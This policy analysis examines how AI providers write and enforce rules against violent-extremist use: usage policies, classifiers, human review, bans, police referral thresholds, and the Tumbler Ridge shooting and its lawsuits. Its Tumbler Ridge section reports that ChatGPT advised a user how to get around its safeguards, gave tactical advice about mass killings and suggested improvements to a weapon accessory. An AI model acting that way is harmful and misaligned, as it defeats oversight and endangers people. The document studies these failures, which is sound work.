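A usage policy lists the uses a provider forbids, and customers accept it when they use the service. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, bar people from using its services for terrorism, violence or threats. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* is more detailed and separately bans inciting, facilitating and promoting violent extremism. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans generating or distributing content that facilitates terrorism or incites violence.

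Grok's maker responded to the GAO findings as SpaceXAI but uses the name SpaceXSI in its current rules. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) bans "pro-terrorist activities" as one way of harming human life or promoting such harm. Mistral AI, a French company, runs the assistant Le Chat and releases open-weight models. Its *Usage Policy* (2025) forbids inciting or glorifying violence or terrorism.

| Provider | Extremism and incitement | Weapons and property | Stated exceptions |
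|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Terrorism, violence, threats | Developing, buying or using weapons; destroying others' property | Case by case, for approved partners |
| Anthropic | Inciting, facilitating or promoting extremism; material support for it | Weapons and explosives; disrupting power grids; violence against property | None in the clause on violence |
| Google | Facilitating extremism; inciting violence | No separate weapons clause; bans instructions for getting illegal goods | Educational, documentary, scientific or artistic work, or substantial public benefit |
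| SpaceXSI | "Pro-terrorist activities"; promoting critical harm to people | Biological, chemical and mass-destruction weapons; destroying property | Written consent for safety testers |
| Mistral AI | Promoting, inciting, threatening or glorifying violence | Weapons development | None |

These differences could affect a user who wants help with a claim of responsibility, such as a letter praising an act of sabotage that damaged an electricity substation but hurt nobody. Anthropic forbids promoting violence against property, so the request would break its rules. SpaceXSI forbids using Grok to destroy property or to promote critical harm to people, but a letter written after the sabotage does not obviously do either. The letter might still count as a "pro-terrorist" activity, a term the policy does not define.

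Anthropic's ban on material support covers the widest range of tasks. Even a request for Claude to correct the grammar of a harmless letter would break the rules if it came from a militant group's media team. Anthropic can only enforce the ban if it knows who the user is, but former Boko Haram members said contacts abroad helped manage their group's accounts.

Mistral AI's policy expressly excludes its open-weight models and products that customers or partners run on their own computers. Under Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3, by contrast, anyone who uses the model agrees not to further violence or terrorism with it. This makes little practical difference when someone runs the model at home, because Meta could at most take the user to court after learning of the misuse from another source.

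### Research, journalism and fiction

Google makes the broadest allowance for legitimate work. Its *We’re updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, which announced the exceptions, also includes journalism. But Google says only that it "may" make exceptions, so a reporter cannot be sure in advance that a request is allowed.

Other parts of Anthropic's policy permit clearly disclosed satire and fiction that might otherwise count as impersonation, and journalism that might otherwise count as surveillance. Anthropic may have thought the clause on extremism needed no such exception, because the clause bans inciting, facilitating and promoting extremism rather than discussing it. A historian who asks Claude to translate an old communiqué for study is not promoting it. It is less clear how the clause applies to a novelist who wants a convincing manifesto for a character, since the manifesto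 could serve as propaganda outside the book.

OpenAI reserves formal exceptions for approved partners, but it does not treat every mention of violence as a breach. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI says it aims to allow neutral questions asked for factual, historical, educational or preventive reasons, while leaving out detailed instructions. It also recognises that people write about violence in fiction. These allowances guide the model and the company's reviewers, and probably matter more to a student or novelist than the partner scheme does.

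Police who work against extremism face tighter limits than charities that study it. OpenAI must approve any law-enforcement use. Anthropic forbids using Claude to decide whom to investigate or to monitor people in police investigations, though it can agree different terms with some government customers. Anthropic permits content moderation and the analysis of anonymised data, which gives charities more freedom to study extremist channels.

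Independent safety testers have the least protection. OpenAI bans "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic and SpaceXSI require permission to try to bypass their safeguards. A provider could close the account of a researcher who ran a covert test like GAO's. These rules prevent attackers from using research as an excuse for their requests, but they also give companies a say in who may test their safeguards.

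### From a message to a flag

An assistant's training is usually the first safeguard a user meets. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to provide instructions, tactics or planning that could meaningfully enable violence. Anthropic trains Claude using a written set of principles and human feedback, according to the company's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). It wants Claude to recognise harmful requests even when a user disguises them as role play. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) adds that outside experts, including specialists in terrorism and radicalisation, help the company test its policies with difficult prompts.

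Classifiers check conversations as they happen. Anthropic's classifiers are versions of Claude prompted or specially trained to detect particular kinds of violation, and several can run at once. They must process trillions of tokens, the fragments of words that models read and write, without using too much computing power or acting on too much harmless content.

When a classifier finds a likely violation, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's answer. In a narrow set of cases, the company can stop Claude from answering. Anthropic does not treat a block as proof that the user broke the rules, which is sensible because a classifier may flag a word that is innocent in context.

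OpenAI also uses reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching. A hash is a short code computed from a file, which lets a company recognise the file without keeping a copy. GIFCT, the technology industry's counter-terrorism forum, runs a database that platforms use to share hashes of extremist material. In early 2024 it held over 2.3 million hashes covering 408,000 distinct images, videos and texts, according to Kelley and colleagues. A provider with access to such a database could spot a user who uploads a known manifesto. The method cannot catch a manifesto that an assistant has just written, because its hash is not in the database.

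Some plans become clear only when someone reads several messages together, as with the Las Vegas attacker's questions. OpenAI says a pattern may emerge only over a long conversation or across several. By April 2026 it had made ChatGPT better at recognising subtle warning signs in long, high-stakes exchanges.

Anthropic uses hierarchical summarisation to find patterns of misuse. A model summarises each interaction, then analyses the summaries together to identify accounts of concern. According to Anthropic's description of how it monitors Claude's use of computers, staff review those users and restrict them if they confirm a violation. The company describes the technique as a check on computer use and hacking, so outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic also uses it to detect people planning violence.

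### Who reviews a flag and what happens next

At OpenAI, trained staff review a flagged account or conversation. They read the exchange and its context, look at the user's behaviour over time, and judge whether the user broke the rules and whether the user may carry out violence. These two judgements can differ, because someone may break the rules by asking for a hateful slogan without planning to hurt anybody. Staff can also pass the case on for closer review, or drop it if the risk is low.

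OpenAI staff investigate the most worrying cases in more depth, assessing the overall risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts advise on difficult cases, including whether the danger is imminent and credible enough for OpenAI to tell the police. OpenAI does not publish the criteria. Secrecy makes it harder for a user to stay just below a threshold, but also prevents outsiders from checking whether the company treats similar users alike.

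Anthropic's Safeguards Team handles detection and enforcement. Google combines automated systems with human review, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* help page. Neither company gives the share of decisions that a person makes, but at Anthropic it is probably small. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026. Reviewing each for five minutes would have taken 950,000 hours, or about six months for 1,000 full-time reviewers. Many of the accounts may have been fake or automated, in which case nobody needed to read their conversations closely.

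When Google confirms a violation, it tells the user in the product, by email, or both. OpenAI and Anthropic also send warnings. All three companies let users appeal a restriction, though Anthropic's customers must log in with the banned account to reach the form. OpenAI asks users who appeal for dates when someone else may have had access to the account, because a thief can make an innocent customer's account look dangerous.

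OpenAI also lets parents link their accounts to a teenager's. It may notify parents when its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress, but parents cannot read the conversations. Several known plotters were teenagers, so a parent might sometimes be able to step in early. But OpenAI describes the notices as a response to distress, and a teenager who calmly plans an attack may not show any.

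When OpenAI bans a user, it may also ban their other accounts and try to detect new ones. Anthropic forbids banned users from using any other account and forbids other people from giving them access, so a friend who lends them a subscription could lose it.

Other providers may not know about the ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people sometimes use different companies' models at different stages of an operation. Anthropic shares intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but no provider appears to have described a shared list of banned users. Such a list would stop some people from moving to a competitor, but it would also extend one company's mistaken ban to every assistant and require companies to exchange personal data about people no court has convicted.

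### What turns a refusal into a ban

A request can be serious enough on its own to lead to a ban. OpenAI says it has zero tolerance for people who use its tools to help commit violence. It aims to remove their access as soon as it determines that they have committed a bannable offence, and it does not promise a warning first. Anthropic also terminates accounts in severe cases, though its help page lists repeated violations as a common reason.

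Under its published rule, Google may respond to repeated violations by limiting a person's use of its AI products, their Google account, or both. The help page does not make clear whether one very serious request would be enough. Losing a Google account can also mean losing email, photographs and documents, so the penalty can be much heavier than losing access to a chatbot.

For less serious breaches, a provider can start with a warning and see whether the behaviour continues. OpenAI's *Why Did I Receive a Warning About My Account?* says that a warning is a notice rather than a suspension, but that further violations may lead to permanent deactivation. A warning makes sense for a user who did not know the rules, but less so for someone who has asked for help with a bombing, who may respond only by phrasing the next request more carefully.

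Repeated violations count differently for business customers. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals*, warnings to companies that use its programming interface depend on thresholds of violations across the whole account. Anthropic does not specify whether a threshold is a fixed number or a share of all requests. If it is a fixed number, an app with 100,000 users could cross it even though each offender made only one bad request. If it is a share, one dangerous user in a large app could go unnoticed.

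Intent is the hardest thing to judge. OpenAI gives it as a reason for human review, since automated systems may miss nuance. A student and a would-be attacker might both ask how earlier manifestos were organised. A reviewer would look at what else each wrote, such as mentions of an essay deadline, a grievance against a particular school, or admiration for an earlier attacker. Because someone may lie about being a student, the stated purpose is weaker evidence than the pattern of questions.

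A real target makes a threat more credible, but none of the five policies requires one for a ban. OpenAI accepts that a dangerous user may never mention the target, method or timing to ChatGPT. Not requiring a target seems right, because a user has no reason to tell an assistant everything. But it leaves more to the reviewer's judgement, and two careful reviewers could disagree about an angry user who has named nobody.

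Information from outside the service can make an account's activity look much more serious. Anthropic's staff watch social media, messaging platforms and hacker forums, and compare what they find with the company's own records. SpaceXSI and Mistral AI invite people to report violations. In OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), investigators started with AI-generated social media posts and eventually banned a cluster of accounts that promoted a supposed think tank in Israel.

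If police or a journalist sent a provider a manifesto, staff could run a similar search for matching passages in recent conversations and find the account that produced them. But no provider appears to have published a case in which such a tip led it to ban a violent extremist.

### Examples of different restrictions

A refusal can come before a ban, as a case from February 2026 shows. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reported that a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign against Japan's prime minister, and ChatGPT refused. The user also asked it to edit status reports about other covert operations. OpenAI's investigators took those requests as evidence of a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026) reported that OpenAI banned accounts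 linked to Chinese law enforcement.

The assistant refused to give the user a plan, but the rest of the conversation helped OpenAI understand who was asking. An extremist could reveal just as much by asking an assistant to correct the grammar in a communiqué. A provider that looked only at refused requests would miss that evidence, because assistants normally do this when asked.

Providers also close groups of accounts at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that posed as a dating agency and targeted young men in Indonesia. OpenAI banned the whole network.

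The public record has far fewer examples involving violent extremism. OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge suspect's account months before the shooting, and one provider locked an account during GAO's test. Neither case shows how providers usually treat extremists, since the first became known because of a later attack and the second involved government investigators.

No provider appears to have announced that it cut off a business customer over extremist use. Anthropic can place an organisation on hold because of unusual activity, and its members can ask for a review. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a forum post from April 2026, a business customer complained that Anthropic had banned the customer's whole organisation. The customer wondered whether conversations about fertiliser, satellites or other farming matters were to blame. Nobody has verified the complaint, but a farm supplier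 could plausibly use some of the same words as someone researching explosives.

A misused business account can also belong to a victim of theft. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes criminals who stole companies' keys for AI services and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Cancelling a stolen key stops the thief but may interrupt the owner's legitimate work. If an extremist used a stolen key, the provider's records would at first link the misuse to the wrong customer.

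### Threat reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Providers publish threat reports on some of their investigations. The reports draw on the original conversations, but providers choose which cases and details to include.

None of the seven harm areas in Anthropic's September report is violent extremism. The areas describe what people did rather than why, so someone with an extremist motive could appear under weapons or hacking. Anthropic lists "politically motivated individuals" among the people it investigated, but that phrase covers many who have nothing to do with violence.

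Anthropic also tries to estimate uplift by asking how AI changed the speed, scale and depth of an operation. This works fairly well for hacking, where investigators can count victims and compare the pace with earlier attacks. With an extremist manifesto, however, the provider could show that Claude wrote it in two minutes, but not how long the person would otherwise have taken or whether anyone found it more persuasive.

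OpenAI's 2026 reports have focused on covert propaganda and fraud. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, published in June, describes two clusters of accounts that probably came from China. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published in October, covers a Russian operation and an Iranian one. A threat team has less to publish about a lone user who asks about an attack, and naming that person could interfere with a police investigation or identify a minor.

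Google has also published threat research on Gemini, including a January 2025 report on government-backed hackers and influence operations. The most relevant figure on extremism came from Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, which required Google to answer questions about terrorist material. Google said that between April 2023 and February 2024, users worldwide submitted 258 reports of suspected AI-generated terrorist or violent extremist content made with Gemini.

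Those 258 reports were complaints that Google had not confirmed as violations, and they predate most of the known plots. They also exclude private conversations that users did not want to report. Still, the figure shows that a provider can produce a count for extremism when a regulator demands one.

### Counts without a denominator

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans in each half-year. It banned 690,000 in the first half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2025), and 1.45 million in the second half, according to the January edition of *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). The number then rose almost eightfold, to 11.4 million, in the first half of 2026.

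The rise does not show that dangerous use grew eightfold, because Claude may have gained users, Anthropic may have improved its detection, or spammers may have created accounts in bulk. Anthropic has also changed how it describes the figures. In August 2025 it mentioned only violations of its usage policy, but the two later editions also mention its terms of service and its rules on supported countries. The total can therefore include both people who open accounts from unsupported countries and people who ask for help with a bombing.

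Anthropic gives more detail about child sexual abuse material. It lists 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026, divided into those from hash-matching and those from a classifier. US law requires companies to report apparent child abuse material they find, but does not require them to count extremist users. Anthropic could presumably publish at least an approximate count of those users, since its classifiers already look for specific kinds of violation.

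Anthropic also reports figures under the EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online services. Its first report covers May to December 2025 and only the parts of Claude.ai that fall within the law. The company notes that the official reporting templates do not always suit a service like Claude.ai. The law was written largely with published content in mind, while most conversations with an assistant are private.

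Even a separate count of extremist bans would be hard to interpret without knowing how many extremists use the service. Suppose a provider has 1,000 extremist users one year and bans 100 of them. The next year it has 400 and bans 200. The published number of bans has doubled even though the number of extremist users has fallen by more than half, because the provider now catches half of them instead of a tenth.

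Nobody can count every extremist user, but providers could test how many they miss. They could take accounts that police have tied to convicted plotters and check whether a classifier flagged them before the arrest, whether a person reviewed the flag, and what that person decided. An outside auditor could then publish the combined results without naming the users. The sample would contain only people the police caught, but it would include some the provider had overlooked, who are missing from the companies' own reports.

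## The Tumbler Ridge case: an account closed and the police not told

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, and then herself. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account over conversations about gun violence, after its staff debated whether to tell the police. The US magazine Mother Jones reported that she had engaged heavily with violent and extremist content online, but no political motive has come to light. The case is still relevant to extremist use of assistants because it is the best-documented decision by any provider to close an account over violent content. Reviewers looking at a politically motivated plotter would likewise have a set of conversations, perhaps a false name, and little idea of what the person was doing offline.

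### From the flag to the attack

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated review system flagged extensive activity by a user describing scenarios of gun violence. Some employees thought the company might need to notify the police. Company leaders decided the account did not meet the threshold for a referral, a "credible and imminent" risk of physical harm, and banned the user instead. The Wall Street Journal first reported these events and OpenAI later confirmed them, according to Mother Jones.

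People disagree about who made the decision and whose advice they rejected. The victims' lawyers say two employees who reviewed the account believed the user posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Lawsuits filed in September 2026 also allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the safety staff.

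*New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, as saying it is "absolutely false" that Lehane had any part in the decision. Kwon also denied that public relations played a role. One of the complaints makes the allegation "on information and belief", which lawyers write when they believe something but cannot yet prove it. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon did not deny that reviewers had recommended a referral.

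OpenAI says that the banned user opened a second account and that it learned of this account only after the shooting. Either its systems did not flag the new conversations, or they did and staff did not connect them with the person they had banned.

On the day of the attack, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school. Another 27 people were wounded, according to the B.C. government (2026).

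The next day, OpenAI met with provincial officials, as both sides had arranged before the shooting. The company did not mention the account. A day later it asked the province for a contact at the RCMP, according to The Canadian Press' *No mention of concerns from OpenAI day after Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The province's version of events does not establish whether the employees at the meeting knew about the banned user. The public learned about the account on 20 February from the Wall Street Journal.

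OpenAI had made a similar late referral in Florida. After learning of the university shooting there in April 2025, it found an account it believed belonged to the suspect and told the police. In both cases the information could help investigators but came too late to prevent the attack.

### What the chat logs added

For seven months, the public knew that OpenAI had flagged the conversations but knew very little about their contents, until Mother Jones published extracts on 24 September. According to The Canadian Press's *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (2026), the magazine reported that ChatGPT had given the user tactical advice about mass killings. OpenAI had closed her first account because she asked about a mass killing at a real public place. On her second account, ChatGPT advised her on how to get around its safeguards and answered questions about a weapon and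 likely casualties.

In November the magazine reported that ChatGPT had also praised a weapon accessory she had made and later suggested improvements.

Mother Jones did not disclose its sources in September and relied on several unnamed people in November. It has also declared a conflict of interest, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright. But a later ruling by a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, partly supports its reports. She wrote on 3 December that media coverage had already made many of the conversations public, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). She also agreed to withhold conversations involving "tactical advice and operational guidance" on explosives or other weapons. Such conversations therefore exist, although her ruling does not confirm every line the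 magazine printed.

If the September report is right, the first account already contained a real target, so the lack of a target cannot explain why OpenAI's leaders thought the case fell short of the threshold. They may have doubted that she meant it, or seen no sign that she would act soon. She attacked a different place, so a warning about the first one might have sent officers to the wrong location, though it could still have given them a name to look into.

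The extracts say less about uplift, because they do not show whether she needed or used the advice.

OpenAI did not respond to several requests for comment from The Canadian Press. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that the Mother Jones reporter was also still waiting for answers. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, called the account "horrifying", and his office said he had not previously known of these conversations.

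*OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) reported that British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history. The RCMP said every company that had received its requests had complied. Both statements can be true, since the police can use legal powers to get the records, while the province was preparing to sue OpenAI.

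### How the referral rule changed

OpenAI published a summary of its rules in August 2025, two months after the ban, and revised its criteria after the shooting. The table compares what it has made public.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | "Credible and imminent" risk in June; "imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" in August | "Imminent and credible risk of harm to others" |
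| Target, means and timing | Role not explained in the August summary | The user need not have discussed them |
| Who assesses the risk | A small team trained on the usage policies | Reviewers, with mental health and behavioural experts on difficult cases |
| What follows | OpenAI "may refer" the case | OpenAI says it notifies the police |
| An account like the one from June 2025 | A ban and no referral | A referral, according to OpenAI |

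OpenAI has mainly changed what it accepts as evidence that a user meets the threshold, and has hardly changed the threshold's wording. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president of global policy, told the Canadian government in late February that the criteria were now more flexible.

O'Leary's assurance that OpenAI would now report the account is hard to assess, because the company gave it after the outcome was known and has not published the detailed criteria. The assurance implies that OpenAI now reports to the police some users it would only have banned in 2025, but outsiders cannot tell whether that means a few dozen people a year or many thousands.

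The rule is harder to apply when a user is suicidal. In August 2025 OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. But many mass shooters are suicidal, and the Tumbler Ridge attacker had a history of suicidal thoughts and involuntary hospital treatment. A reviewer may have to decide which rule applies from a conversation in which the user talks about dying and says little about anyone else.

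The rule also depends on someone at OpenAI seeing the conversation. More than 9 million people use ChatGPT through business plans whose terms largely keep their chats from the company, according to Mother Jones. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor those accounts for safety, but an AI specialist told the magazine that they were often "a total blind spot". A threat-assessment expert had seen about half a dozen recent cases involving chatbots, most of them about possible violence at a workplace.

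Other companies have published less about their thresholds. Anthropic's policy is to share intelligence with authorities "where appropriate", which leaves the decision almost entirely to its own judgement. Google's general policy on government requests allows it to hand over user data in an emergency to prevent death or serious physical harm. That policy covers responses to police requests, but a provider that spots a dangerous user has to decide whether to contact the police before they ask.

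### What Canadian governments have asked for

OpenAI executives travelled to Ottawa in late February to meet the government, and Canadian authorities promised national rules requiring technology companies to report threats. Sam Altman met Solomon in March and reportedly agreed to make safety changes, according to Tech Newsday's *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT failed to alert authorities before Tumbler Ridge shooting*. In April he apologised to the town in a letter, saying he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement", CJDC-TV reported.

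A reporting law would take some of the decision away from companies, but lawmakers would still have to choose a threshold. If they copied "credible and imminent", a company could make the same judgement OpenAI made in June 2025 and believe it had obeyed the law. Lawmakers would also have to say who receives the reports, how quickly a company must send them, and whether it must search for threats or only report those it happens to find.

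In September Sharma also asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to create a "clearer pathway" for holding people and companies accountable for what an AI does. Michael Shapray, a Vancouver lawyer, suggested that a reform could cover recklessness or wilful blindness by those responsible. Such a reform would address the help ChatGPT gave, unlike a reporting law, which would address what OpenAI's staff knew and did not disclose. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said criminal charges should follow if the Mother Jones report was accurate. Sharma said that was a matter for the RCMP, which was still investigating.

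The province's privacy commissioner has opened a separate investigation and ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the shooting. OpenAI is challenging the order in the B.C. Supreme Court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

### The lawsuits

The parents of a critically wounded girl filed the first civil suit in March 2026 (The Associated Press, 2026). Families of seven victims sued in California in April, and 30 people who had been at the school, including students and teachers, sued on 2 September. Eby blamed OpenAI for the September suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026).

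British Columbia filed its own suit on 21 September. It wants damages and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence, according to Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026), which relays the Guardian's reporting. By November OpenAI and Altman faced 41 suits in California, including one from the local school district.

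On 18 November the defendants asked the court to dismiss all 41. They argued that they had no duty to warn the police, and that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with a chatbot as it covers books and video games. The free-speech argument seems better suited to the claim that ChatGPT's answers helped the attacker than to the complaint about not telling the police, which concerns something OpenAI's staff chose not to do after reading the conversations.

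One plaintiff, whose wife died at the school, compares OpenAI to a psychotherapist, arguing that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including the attacker. The California Supreme Court held in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976) that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients threaten. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

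That reply is probably right about the existing rule, but a court could still extend the rule's reasoning to a new kind of listener. Another difficulty for the plaintiffs is that California limits a therapist's duty to threats against a reasonably identifiable victim, and nobody has reported that the attacker named the people she later killed. The province's case is similarly uncertain. A lawyer who examined it describes the legal theory as new and the obstacles as real (Lee, in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*).

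The two sides also disagree about where to hold the trial. OpenAI has argued for British Columbia, where the shooting happened. The plaintiffs answer that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that the province's wrongful death rules could let some families recover little more than funeral costs.

Corley's decision of 3 December was about whether the chat logs should stay sealed, and did not settle whether OpenAI had a duty to warn. OpenAI had cited provincial privacy law, the police investigation and the US Stored Communications Act, which restricts when companies may disclose users' messages. The judge found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT, and noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked to keep the logs sealed. She ordered their release on 8 December, except for the conversations about weapons and explosives. She described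 ChatGPT's answers to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems as "a central issue" in the lawsuits.

### The case for telling the police sooner

OpenAI had already done the hardest part of the work when it closed the account. Its software had flagged one user among hundreds of millions, and trained people had read her conversations and found them worrying enough to argue about. The remaining step was to tell someone who could find out more about her.

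Local police had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire, and at one point they had confiscated guns from the house and later returned them. OpenAI's reviewers had only her chats, which the police did not know about. Either the chats or the police history alone might have looked like the record of a troubled teenager, but together they might have justified a visit, a conversation with her family and another look at whether anyone in the house should have guns.

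Requiring a threat to be imminent can rule out a referral when it would be most useful, while the police still have time to speak to the person. The boy in Pirkkala prepared for six months, and the Palm Springs bomber researched explosives almost four months before his attack. Once an attack is clearly imminent, the police may have only hours to find the person planning it.

A friend, teacher or stranger who is alarmed by a social media post can call the police. Conversations with an assistant are private, so if the provider doesn't report them, probably nobody outside the company will know. A Canadian law-enforcement source told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit corporate risk. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, wants a legal duty to report violent threats because, he says, the only people checking the safety systems now are those who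 profit from them.

A needless visit is also a much smaller harm than eight deaths, and a referral does not have to send armed officers to someone's home. In some places, police and mental health professionals work together in threat-assessment teams, which gather information before choosing a response and could start by calling the school.

### The case for keeping the threshold high

The attacker's history can also support the opposite conclusion, that a report to police might not have prevented the attack. Police and health services had already seen several warning signs, and the authorities had given the guns back, though officials said those were not the ones she used. A report about violent scenarios typed into a chatbot might have led only to one short interview, eight months before the attack. Michael German, a former FBI agent who investigated violent extremism, told Mother Jones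 that officers have often failed to respond properly to reports they received.

German also warned that this kind of monitoring produces many false alarms. With hundreds of millions of users, even a small error rate would get a great many harmless people reported to the police, including novelists, people venting about a boss, and people frightened by violent thoughts they will never act on. Some of them could lose a job or a friend's trust after a police visit. For someone in a mental health crisis, the visit could end in a dangerous confrontation. Thousands of weak reports would also make it harder for the police to notice the few serious ones.

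A company with users worldwide has to consider police forces very different from Canada's. In a country that treats dissent as terrorism, a low threshold for reporting users could lead the company to inform on people who write angrily about the government. It could set different thresholds for different countries, but it would then have to decide which governments to trust.

Fear of the police could also stop people from asking for help. Someone ashamed of a violent thought may find it easier to tell a chatbot than a doctor, and a good answer might persuade them to see a doctor. If users expect to be reported to the police, some will stay silent, and others will switch to an open-weight model at home, where no provider can see what they write.

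There is some evidence from psychotherapy that a duty to warn could lead to deaths as well as prevent them. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states and found that laws requiring therapists to warn about dangerous patients raised homicides by about 5 per cent, possibly because patients stopped confiding in therapists or avoided treatment. This is only one study, though, and a chatbot that sometimes gives tactical advice is not closely comparable to a therapist.

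### What evidence would decide between them

The two sides are partly arguing about different words in OpenAI's threshold. The worry about missed plots is mostly about "imminent", while the worry about false alarms is mostly about "credible", because a company that relaxes that requirement will report many people who mean nothing by what they write. A provider could report threats that its reviewers find credible, even with no sign of a date, without reporting the much larger number of users whose words are merely disturbing. If two reviewers did find the Tumbler Ridge account credible, this rule would have covered it. OpenAI could check whether the rule would produce a manageable number of referrals.

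The company could test the new criteria by applying them to every account it banned for violent content in 2025, without telling reviewers which one belonged to the attacker. The case for the change would be strong if they picked out her account and 50 others, but much weaker if they picked out 20,000 or missed hers. An independent body could then compare the selected accounts with police records to see how many of the users later hurt someone or came close.

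Records of what happened after each referral would be even more useful. OpenAI knows how many users it has reported since February 2026, and the police know what they found. Combined, their records could show how often officers found weapons or a plan, did nothing, or made matters worse by visiting.

The RCMP's files could help show what officers could lawfully have done with a report in June 2025. An inquiry could look at how the same detachment handled similar tips that year, and whether officers had grounds to search for guns or ask a court for a peace bond.

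The effect of police reporting on people seeking help is the hardest to measure, because those who stop confiding leave no record. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of a group of volunteers that staff might report a dangerous conversation to the police, then ask everyone to discuss violent or shameful thoughts with an assistant. If the warned half disclosed much less and was no more likely to accept advice to see a doctor, this would strengthen the argument for a high reporting threshold, which is now supported mainly by evidence from psychotherapy.

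## What closing an account achieves and what it costs

Very few users are planning violence, so even an accurate classifier built to find them will flag far more harmless users than dangerous ones. This limits what a provider can fairly do with a flag.

### The arithmetic of rare events

The following figures are invented. An assistant has 1 billion users, of whom 100 are planning violence. A classifier catches 99 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. A second review then keeps 95 per cent of the true flags and 0.1 per cent of the false ones.

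| Stage | Planners | Harmless users | Planners as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 100 | About 1 billion | 1 in 10 million |
| After the classifier | 99 | About 1 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| After the second review | About 94 | About 1,000 | 1 in 12 |

If the provider automatically banned everyone the classifier flagged, it would close about a million harmless accounts to stop 99 planners. Banning only after the second review would close about 1,000 harmless accounts. Many people might accept that number if users could appeal and get their accounts back quickly.

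The same list is harder to defend for referrals to the police, who would receive the names of about 11 harmless people for every planner. That ratio might be tolerable if officers began by checking their own records, but it would be a poor basis for searching someone's home.

Most of the improvement comes from the second review, and an error rate of 0.1 per cent is hard to achieve. If reviewers wrongly kept 1 per cent of the harmless users, about 10,000 would remain and fewer than one name in 100 would belong to a planner. The messages that misled the classifier may also mislead the reviewers. At five minutes a flag, reviewing a million flags would take about 83,000 hours, or a year's work for some 50 people.

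The result also depends on how many planners there are, which nobody knows. With 1,000 planners instead of 100, the second review would leave about 940 of them on the list with the same 1,000 harmless users, so almost half the names would belong to planners. A provider can get a similar improvement by concentrating on accounts that show several warning signs, but it will then miss planners who show only one.

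### What a ban can do

A ban interrupts the user, who loses the conversation and an assistant that may have stored earlier questions. This may lead someone who is still considering an idea to drop it, but a user who already has an answer loses much less. In GAO's test, one provider locked the account after its assistant had supplied the information.

Closing an account may delay an attack, but the delay is useful only if someone acts during it. Eight months passed between the Tumbler Ridge ban and the shooting, and the police did not know there was anything to investigate.

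A ban can preserve evidence if the provider keeps the conversations after closing the account. US agencies can ask a company to preserve data for 90 days while they seek the legal authority to obtain it, according to Anthropic's explanation of government requests. But investigators can only ask about an account they know exists. A ban can also deprive investigators of evidence, because the user learns that someone has noticed and may wipe a phone, and the provider can no longer see what the user asks next.

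Bans could serve as a warning to other extremists, but only if they hear about them, and providers rarely announce bans of this kind. Groups that share accounts would notice a ban. *Voice of Khorasan* has already told its readers to be careful about what they give chatbots. Fear of discovery may make people stop using an assistant, or it may only make them more cautious.

How much closing an account achieves also depends on how much the assistant was helping. The CTC Sentinel article *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats* finds limited evidence that generative AI significantly improves terrorists' ability to carry out attacks. If so, a ban removes only a modest advantage, and its main benefit may be that a person at the company has read the conversation and can alert someone.

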